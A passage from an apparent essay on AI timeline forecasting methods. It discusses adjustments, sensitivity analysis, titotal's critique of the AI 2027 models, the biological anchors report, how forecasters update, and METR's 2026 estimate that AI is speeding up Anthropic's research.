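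The adjustment can be defended because it is public. Lifland published the model's distribution, his own and the reasons for the difference, so others can eventually score the two distributions separately. If the model's unadjusted distribution does better over many forecasts, he should stop adjusting.

Some adjustments are also precise enough for others to repeat. Halstead thought the model overstated the chance of a very slow transition from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, because it ignores AI's help in designing and producing chips. For each simulation, he drew a maximum length for the transition, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unforeseen delays. Someone who thinks the two-year limit is too strict can remove it and rerun the simulations.

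There is little evidence so far of how well these adjustments work. Lifland's December change now seems to have been in the wrong direction, since by November 2026 he and his colleagues thought that even a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027. But this compares his forecast with a later opinion, because the milestone hasn't arrived yet.

### How wide the final range should be

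According to an argument for "broad timelines" that was widely discussed in 2026, forecasters should spread probability over decades because well-informed people with different backgrounds still give very different dates. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that nearly all of those who disagree are mistaken, even though each of them could say the same about the forecaster.

The experts' own distributions partly support it. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo, whom many people regard as a leading advocate of short timelines, gave TED-AI an 80% range of 2027 to after 2050. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive by then.

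By this standard, Kokotajlo's August range for the Automated Coder, from January 2027 to April 2030, looks too narrow. Lifland put nearly half of his probability after April 2030. Weighting the three August forecasts equally gives about a two-thirds chance of an Automated Coder by that date, while Kokotajlo gave 90%. He could reasonably stay above two-thirds if he has better evidence or a better record than his colleagues, but he would need to explain why their information should count for so little.

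If every forecaster moves towards the average of other people's views and publishes only the result, later readers will count the same few opinions many times. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing both the distribution they reached by their own reasoning and the one that takes account of other people's views.

The probabilities within a range matter even when the range is wide. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A government told only that it would arrive "some time in the next 25 years" might wait, even though a 28% chance of arrival before the next president takes office would be a good reason to prepare now.

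The right width for a range also changes with the evidence. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should narrow its range on average, but could widen it if progress was slower than expected.

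## Checking the model before relying on it

A wrong equation or a bug in the code can make a forecast off by years, even if the forecaster chose every range carefully and ran thousands of simulations. Forecasters can catch many of these mistakes by varying one input at a time, running the model on past data, comparing it with a simpler model, and asking an outsider to read the code.

### Varying one input at a time

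In a sensitivity analysis, the forecaster raises each input in turn from the bottom of its range to the top and records how far the median date moves. The inputs that move the date most are most worth researching. Kwa did this for the eight-parameter model in the note for METR, letting the other inputs vary over their usual ranges. The speed of automation (1/v) and the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β) mattered most, though even a β of 0.9 moved the median only to 2034. Labour's share of research output made little difference, because labour and computing power were both growing so fast.

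One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely.

This parameter's effect depends on another input, the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. In the extrapolation from Mythos Preview's 3 hours, making each doubling 10% shorter than the last moved the date for reaching a one-work-year horizon 12 months earlier. For a horizon of 125 work-years, roughly the model's median requirement when Kwa examined it, the date would move 33 months earlier. Kokotajlo's requirement was far lower, which probably explains why switching to steady doubling moved his date by only five years. Varying one input at a time can miss such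 effects, so the inputs with the largest effects are worth varying in pairs as well.

In August, Lifland and colleagues shifted most of their weight to the coding uplift forecast, partly because it depends much less on whether the growth speeds up. That seems the right response to an input that strongly affects the forecast but can't be measured, since more argument about its value would probably not have helped.

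### Running the model on past data

In a backtest, the forecaster starts the model at an earlier date, gives it only what people knew then, and compares its output with what happened next. Kwa wanted to do this but judged it infeasible for the years before 2026, because Kwa's model is mainly about AI automating AI research and there was very little of that before 2025.

The recent past can still rule out some settings. If having AI was equivalent to having 1.6 times as many software engineers at the start of 2026, then in Kwa's model AI did 37.5% of the work. If it did at most 20% a year earlier, the log odds of automation rose by about 0.9 in that year. Kwa calculated that at this rate AI would do 95% of the work by the time its horizon reached 14 years, well short of 125 years. So the settings that lead to 2049 fit badly with the recent past. The weak point is the figure of 1.6, which was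 an estimate from the AI Futures Model. It was also a misprint for 1.8, which would make the rise steeper.

### Comparing it with a simpler model

With Kokotajlo's August settings, the three-parameter uplift formula gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder, and the uplift version of the full simulation gives October 2027. The full simulation's date is earlier, as expected, because its uplift grows faster as AI nears the milestone and AI also speeds up the research. If the two dates had been five years apart, Kokotajlo would have needed to find out which extra feature caused the gap and decide whether he believed in it.

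This check can't expose a mistake that both models contain. Both use Kokotajlo's guess of 2 for present uplift, so if that guess is wrong, both models will be wrong.

### An outsider reads the code

Developers can overlook their own shortcuts for a long time. Until August 2026, the code of the AI Futures Model assumed that AI was not speeding up current progress. This was harmless while AI contributed almost nothing. As AI began to help, the model underestimated how much effective compute was behind recent gains, and therefore how much more an Automated Coder would need, so its forecast dates were too early. Lifland and colleagues found and fixed the problem themselves.

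Few forecasts have had an outside review as thorough as titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025. titotal is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, and the models' code was only about 300 lines long. Lifland checked the review for factual errors before it was published, then he and Kokotajlo responded to it.

The model gave about 40% probability to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. The date at which such a curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When a Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

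If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve climbs from 15 minutes to ten work-years in 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds nearly 36 doublings but only 8 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, those 36 would take more than 13 years, which is why the median in the Reddit user's test moved to 2035. The change hardly affected the part of the model that produced the earliest dates, so someone relying on that part would have kept almost the same forecast after learning that current AI was useless.

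Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. A revised model, which they had posted that month without announcing it, already used a range for the 10% figure and let the acceleration begin at a later horizon in some simulations. They also dropped one of their supporting arguments, that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal had shown that the shorter delay makes past growth look faster than it was, which counts against the curve.

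They stood by the idea itself. Lifland had put the chance of superexponential growth, apart from any help from AI, at 45%, because he thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He said that even without superexponential growth, their other assumptions gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. titotal replied that on the median curve AI would go from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks. That is too short for new chips, data or staff to matter, and the model counted AI's own research separately, so something else would have to cause the jump. Lifland's argument about difficulty doesn't really explain what that would be.

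**Early speed-ups.** The model assumed that AI was already making algorithmic progress about 10% faster in early 2025, and that this help would grow. titotal applied the equation to earlier years and found that it implied progress was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated only 3–30% for AI's contribution over that period. The forecasters had set the 2025 multiplier at 1.1 without noticing that the formula gave values well below 1 for earlier years. To match both 1.1 in 2025 and 1 in 2022, they would have had to assume that even superhuman coders made algorithmic progress only 1.17 times as fast.

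This equation had a large effect on the forecast. In the more detailed version of the model, removing the speed-ups delayed Lifland's median by four years. titotal later suggested fixing the equation by treating progress as a human part plus an AI part and letting only the AI part grow exponentially. In the weakest of their answers, Lifland and Kokotajlo said that they hadn't had time to look into this objection deeply, that it mostly concerned the older version, and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable.

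*AI 2027* included a chart of time horizons rising steeply, and Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo later used versions of it to show that new AI models were keeping to the prediction. The model had not produced the curve. The caption said each doubling was 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The original chart also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better. Lifland told titotal that the curve was meant to give "a rough sense" of the model. He then plotted real simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, agreed that the published curve was not representative of them, and apologized.

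People still use the *AI 2027* curve to judge the forecast. In November 2026 Naam reported that the curve put AI's horizon at 111 times what OpenAI observed on real work and 114 times what Google observed. If Naam took those values from the chart, the comparison is evidence against the chart, and someone would have to run the model to find out how badly the model did.

**Benchmarks and gaps.** Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the more detailed version of the model, which was supposed to depend less on the shape of the horizon curve. It began with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks from METR, and forecast when AI would match the best human score of about 1.5. The write-up described fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores. titotal found that the code never used the fit. Each forecaster had simply entered a range of dates, and these differed a good deal from the fitted result:

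| Source of the date | 80% range for matching the best human score |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |

The fit also depended on an assumed ceiling for the S-shaped curve, which the forecasters set at 2.0. They reported that moving it between 1.75 and 2.25 changed little, but every value they tried was above the human score that AI had to reach. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach that score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve had already almost levelled off.

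Lifland and Kokotajlo replied, fairly, that fitting the ceiling to the data gives about 0.5, which cannot be right because reference solutions already score 1.0. They also defended adjusting a fitted date by judgement, but agreed that the write-up should have said they had done so. They accepted that perhaps the RE-Bench step, which was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its time horizons, shouldn't be there. titotal withdrew the accusation of a falsehood after finding the entered dates in one of the write-up's tables.

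A line-by-line reading can turn up smaller inconsistencies. To estimate one of the later gaps, the forecasters assumed the horizon would by then be doubling every three months, but in their own superexponential simulations it was doubling every 1.2 months at that point.

**Other curves through the same points.** METR's data at the time covered 11 AI models. titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting the data, without endorsing any of them. titotal then read off when each curve would reach the time horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed.

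| Curve | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential curve with speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| A gentle upward bend, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
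| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Lifland thought titotal's gently bending curve was less plausible than his own. He also argued that a forecast should include every factor likely to matter, even those without data. titotal thought 11 data points were too few to justify a model with six or more parameters.

There is now some evidence on which curve was right. The first two have failed, since the 80% horizon reported for Mythos Preview in April 2026 was 3 hours, far short of 1.5 months, which is about 250 working hours. The horizon had risen from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in about 14 months, doubling every four months. That is almost exactly the pace of the third curve, whose two dates imply an 80-fold rise in two years. METR had extrapolated the pace since 2019, which a cautious reader of titotal's review might also have preferred, but that pace was too slow.

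Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They maintained that the critique did not overturn their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they also said that it would not change their median much, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

### What the rebuild found

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published its replacement, the AI Futures Model, and explained how far the forecast date for a superhuman coder had moved. With Lifland's median settings and a superexponential horizon, the old time horizon model gave January 2027. The new one gave December 2031, which was also a little over three years later than the September 2028 date from the old model's steady-doubling version.

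| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | About 2 years later |
| Revised parameters, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year later |

The largest change was to the early speed-ups. Part of it came from adding diminishing returns, and the rest from how the model estimated AI's effect on research speed between the present and the milestone. In the old model, an AI halfway to a superhuman coder (counting in factors of ten of effective compute) gave half the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the final speed-up were tenfold, the halfway AI would already make research 3.2 times as fast. The new model's intermediate values are much lower. A bug accounted for about half of this difference,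 and an over-optimistic method for the other half.

titotal had picked out the right part of the model, by noticing that it clashed with the past, without finding either of these causes. The developers found them later by working through the equations again. Only about 0.6 of the five years came from AI's 80% horizon growing more slowly than they had predicted, so waiting for new data would have exposed very little of the problem.

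The rebuild also made the model much more complicated, against titotal's general advice that a complicated model is often worse than a simple one when data are sparse. But leaving out experiments' need for computing power had put the earlier forecast off by a year, and a simpler model would not have fixed that. The new code also had errors, and nine days after publication the developers corrected one that had made the superhuman coder's date slightly too early.

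### The biological anchors report

Most timeline models are too recent for anyone to compare their inputs with several years of later data. The main exception is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits the forecast and the criticisms of it.

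Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the day, had taken about 10²³ calculations. Cotra estimated how many the milestone would require by comparison with biology, which gave several very different "anchors". Some multiplied the computing power of a human brain by an amount of training that depended on whether the AI had to plan over seconds or years. The largest counted the calculations in every animal brain throughout evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors, projected how fast effective compute would grow, and calculated when there would be enough to reach the milestone, with a median of around 2050.

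In his 2023 takeoff model, Tom Davidson kept this kind of requirement and added the feedback from AI doing research. He divided AI research and chip research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute an AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, though the AI Futures Project puts Davidson's date at 2040.

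Two years later, John Crox compared the inputs with data that Epoch AI had gathered since. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. They had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which they had expected to be about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%.

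A rough calculation shows how much that one number mattered, assuming a requirement of twelve factors of ten beyond GPT-3 and no feedback from AI doing research.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Computing power corrected | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

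The anchors mattered much less, although they attracted most of the argument. At the original growth rate, a requirement ten times larger delays the date by less than two years. Astral Codex Ten adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

Cotra had taken the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broader goal of transformative AI. Later work showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching an old image classifier was an easy task by then, so the paper's rate was already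 too low, and Cotra's adjustment made the error worse. She had written that she spent less time on this component than on any other.

### What breaking the forecast into parts gained

The date forecast in 2020 now looks about twenty years too late despite the model's detail, but that detail let people find the fault. The blogger nostalgebraist complained early on that the elaborate model depended on one or two poorly supported numbers. He mainly suspected the figure for the falling price of computing, but mentioned algorithmic progress in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra had assumed. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

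Although that 2030 date matches current opinion, the repaired model is still unproven because the milestone hasn't arrived. Some forecasts from simpler methods also match current opinion. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used little more than the brain's computing speed to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec had used the same idea to predict 2010, then changed his date to 2040. With dates spread over thirty years, one of them was likely to seem accurate eventually.

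Cotra did a kind of sensitivity analysis by discussing which inputs mattered and letting readers change them. The forecast still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computing. With a range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithmic progress, the early 2030s would have been well within the forecast, and Cotra would have seen where to spend more time.

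### After the November 2026 evidence

The biggest correction in the rebuilt model was a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research early on. Less than a year later, Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration from METR's report on Anthropic, which suggested that AI was helping more than the new model had predicted. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in August, the model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%.

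Even so, the old model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug, and its developers were right to fix both. But a model can contain errors that push the date in opposite directions, and correcting only the ones that make it too early can make the forecast less accurate even though the model has improved. The developers have looked for what the new model gets wrong but have not reached a firm conclusion.

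The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, METR's figure of 1.9 for the total speed-up had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed 80% of the extra speed to AI, but labelled that figure a guess. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives the 1.7. The same calculation for 1.1 and 2.9 gives 1.08 and 2.5, and 1.08 would be consistent with a model that predicts slow progress.

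The shape of the trend is also open to argument, as it was with titotal's six curves. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the points quite well. METR argues against a jump alone, but this version still includes an acceleration, though a smaller one. Cotra offers a consistency check that points the other way. She estimates that doubling overall progress would require researchers to work about ten times as fast, and Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. This is only modest support, because staff reports have probably been too high before.

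Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution reached 1.7 in November. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was then February 2027. Requiring the simulations to match an estimated 1.2 in May as well made the date later, because that implies slower growth between the two months. Filtering like this is a reasonable way to use new data, but here it discards more than 96% of the runs, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The remaining runs have unusual inputs, and if the fault is in the equations, their dates may be no better than those of the discarded runs. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July to September 2027, which is some evidence that the early date doesn't come only from the filtering.

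Most of titotal's objections to the 2025 model still stand, since they concerned its equations, code and presentation. But they were not evidence for a late date, and titotal declined to offer one. Anyone who ruled out 2027 after reading the review made a mistake that Astral Codex Ten also found among critics of biological anchors, who treated doubt about a forecast as a reason to expect nothing unusual. The November evidence does count somewhat against titotal's confident claim that AI could not set off a runaway through software alone.

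The rebuilt model's December 2031 date for a superhuman coder now looks too late, though the evidence against it comes from one company. The same evidence allows the backtest that Kwa had to skip. Someone could start each model in October 2025 with the inputs known then and compare its predicted speed-up for the following year with METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, though a range that wide would rule out only the most extreme settings.

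## Updating the forecast as evidence arrives

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, each time towards earlier dates. The November revision was the largest and rested mainly on one report about one company. Readers can more easily judge whether a forecaster has updated too much or too little if the forecaster said beforehand what evidence would change the forecast.

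### Saying in advance what would change the forecast

People can easily fit news to what they already believe. If a new AI model is somewhat better than the last one, someone who expects AGI in 2028 can call it on trend, while someone who expects it in 2045 can call it incremental. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down in advance a measurement, the value they expect, and how far a higher or lower value would move their forecast date.

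Kokotajlo did part of this when he answered readers of the December 2025 model on the AI Futures Project's blog. He was eager for real data on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, which the model predicts. If the data diverged too far from the prediction, he said he would adjust the parameters and see how the dates changed. He also named continual learning, an AI's ability to keep learning after its training ends, as a milestone that would probably come shortly before AGI. He guessed that it would be mostly solved by January 2029 or 2030. Some Anthropic employees expected a satisfactory solution during 2026, which he thought would put events exactly on the schedule of *AI 2027* if they were right.

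Both are good choices, since people could observe them before AGI arrives and either could turn out to be faster or slower than he expected. But he didn't say how much divergence would be too much, or who would decide that continual learning was mostly solved.

A simulation can supply the missing numbers. Each run of the AI Futures Model gives a speed-up for every month and a date for each milestone. Before the data come in, a forecaster can group the runs by their speed-up for next November and note the median date in each group. The forecaster then has a new date ready for whatever speed-up someone measures. Lifland and colleagues sorted their runs this way in November 2026, but only after reading METR's report.

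### Changes nobody should be able to foresee

A forecaster who expects to have shorter timelines in six months should shorten them now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 40% chance by 2030 and thinks the next generation of models will either raise that to 55% or lower it to 30%. This forecast is consistent only if they give the rise a 40% chance and the fall a 60% chance. If they think the rise is more likely than that, their current forecast is too low.

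The rule applies to probabilities, and median dates can break it in one harmless way. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen at any moment, with a median wait of two years. If it hasn't happened after a year, the median wait is still two years, so the median date has moved a year later. Anyone could have foreseen that the date would move if the event didn't happen, but there was a 29% chance that it would happen within that year.

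The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given since 2018. The April 2026 row is calculated from the shift of about a year and a half that they reported that month.

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
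| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The oldest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 median is a guess based on the 30% chance by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which may come before AGI, so some of the twenty-year drop that year could come from forecasting a different event.

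His median then stayed between 2027 and 2030 for five years. It reached 2027 in December 2022 and remained there in January 2025, while the expected wait shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. An unchanged median can still reflect new evidence, because without signs of progress it would have moved later. In February 2025 he moved to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him that a large gap remained between doing well on benchmarks and replacing programmers. He suspected their argument convinced him because a slowdown in pretraining had already changed his intuitions.

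Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. He made the first change after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He made one of the subsequent changes partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. He then moved his median later in two steps, to 2035, as he and his colleagues corrected the *AI 2027* model and saw early results from its replacement.

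If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about one time in sixteen, so the run alone doesn't show a bias. But a plausible cause is that in 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people who work on AI and its safety were biased towards them or selected for holding them. If a discount like that is too large and the forecaster reduces it gradually as evidence arrives, every revision goes the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that progress over the previous 18 months was faster than most forecasters had expected, which suggests that Lifland was not alone in this.

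A forecaster who notices such a run in their own record should move further at the next revision, until a later date seems as likely as an earlier one. But they shouldn't assume the run will continue, since anyone who projected Lifland's cuts forward in April 2025 would have been wrong for the rest of that year.

### A forecaster who moved later

Many people's timelines lengthened in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* traces the earlier excitement to reasoning models and the hope that training them on mathematics and coding would also make them better at messier work. The excitement faded as people became less hopeful about this.

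In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published an unusually clear account of how he changed his forecast. At the start of the year he had thought progress might be very fast, with AI perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by the summer. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He thought the faster growth in 2025 could be a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth near the old rate.

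| Full automation of AI research | January 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| From then to the start of 2033 | 25% | 30% |
| Later or never | 50% | 55% |

Because he gave probabilities for two dates instead of a single median, readers can see that he moved ten percentage points out of the early years, half to the next four years and half to later. He considered raising the 2033 figure, since a fairly fast and steady trend gives more reason to trust a long extrapolation, but decided that the absence of very fast progress outweighed this.

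A reader asked whether the forecaster was reading too much into one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap. Redwood Research replied that most of the change in the forecast came from the whole year's evidence, and that the release had only prompted him to write it up. A big release is a sensible occasion to review all the accumulated evidence, including evidence that was too slight to prompt a revision when it appeared.

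He also told readers what rate of progress would prove him wrong and reverse the cut. For AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days on average. He gave that about a 25% chance and expected a doubling time of 170 days. Five months later, METR's revised measurements put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. With hindsight, the cut moved his forecast in the wrong direction, and Greenblatt has since raised his probability for the start of 2029 to a bit below 30%, slightly above where he began.

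### April and August 2026

A forecast can change because the forecaster put new values into the same model or because they changed the model. Readers need to know which, since only new values reflect new information about the world. A changed model means the forecaster now thinks the old one handled the same facts badly. The December 2025 rebuild was mostly a change to the model.

In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* kept the same model but revised the estimates used in it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. Their median forecasts for the Automated Coder's arrival moved about 18 months earlier.

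| Median for the Automated Coder | Before April | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The extrapolation formula gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3 hours, with steady doubling, Kokotajlo's old inputs give 11 doublings of 5.5 months, or 60 months. His new ones give 9.4 doublings of 4 months, or 38 months. Changing only the doubling time accounts for 16 of the 22 months' difference. So most of the move came from the doubling time, which had data behind it and had changed partly because METR changed its tasks. The rest came from his impression of how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was.

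Lifland shortened his doubling time by only one month, but his median moved about as far. He thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of roughly 125 years, about 16 doublings from 3 hours, so taking a month off each doubling saves about 16 months. Two people can therefore make similar updates on the same news for quite different reasons.

The April update also gave a little weight to the opinions of AI company researchers, some of whom still expected automated research sooner than the forecasters did. The forecasters counted these opinions as evidence, even though people at AI companies often say such things, because if nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it. The fact that some researchers did think it possible must therefore count slightly in its favour.

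In August, Lifland and colleagues changed the model, adding coding uplift and revenue as ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires. They described their timelines as only slightly shorter, but Kokotajlo's expected wait for the milestone fell considerably, from about 26 months in April to 15 months in August. When a forecaster changes the model and its inputs together, running the old model with the new inputs shows how much of the shift each one caused. That comparison would have been worth publishing in August, even though the old and new methods gave similar dates.

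### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the data Kokotajlo had been waiting for, an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it for 11 weeks between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic did not give METR unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models.

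METR's figure of 1.9 means that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

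*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was one jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. That is much harder to argue given the models the company has since released internally.

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But according to Cotra, Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

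Outsiders can at least work out what else would have to be true for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that researchers' labour would have to increase tenfold. Cotra reasons that progress depends on training compute and better software, so if training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software improvements depend about equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so if only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of that factor, which is four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the increase has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

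Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold speed-up, which seems to fit, but Tadepalli points out that they did so by adding emoji to informal Slack polls, which METR itself treats as very loose evidence. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

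The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this comparison because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is far too large for that omission to explain, so the staff reports are only weak support for METR's estimate.

Tadepalli's other explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experiment compute, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more of it. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth of experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That would account for about a quarter of the acceleration METR measured, only slightly more than the fifth METR already allows for causes other than AI. Tadepalli suspects that experiments contributed as much as AI did, but that would have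 required Anthropic to increase experiment compute a good deal more.

The distinction between the two causes matters for the forecast because better AI can keep producing better AI, at least for a time, while a company that moves chips from other uses to experiments will eventually run out of chips to move.

### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) no earlier than 2028. Now they all thought SAR would likely arrive during 2027, and they named METR's report as the biggest reason. They inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration from it, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

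They estimated the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each benchmark point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
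| Extend the speed-ups that staff report, at a steady doubling time | Mid-2028 |

The first date is the earliest partly because, in most of the surviving simulations, AI has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The simulations also account for AI further speeding up its own progress, which the simple extrapolations leave out.

Four of the five methods put the date in 2027, but they rely on much the same information from Anthropic. If its benchmark scores or its staff's impressions are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong together. The forecasters also cite a small model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year. The model assumes that software improvements alone can set off runaway progress, so people who doubt that assumption have no reason to accept its prediction.

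### How far one measurement should move a forecast

Keeping only the matching simulations answers the question "When will SAR arrive if the acceleration really is 1.7?" The forecaster still has to decide how likely that is, and Bayes' rule gives the method:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if false).

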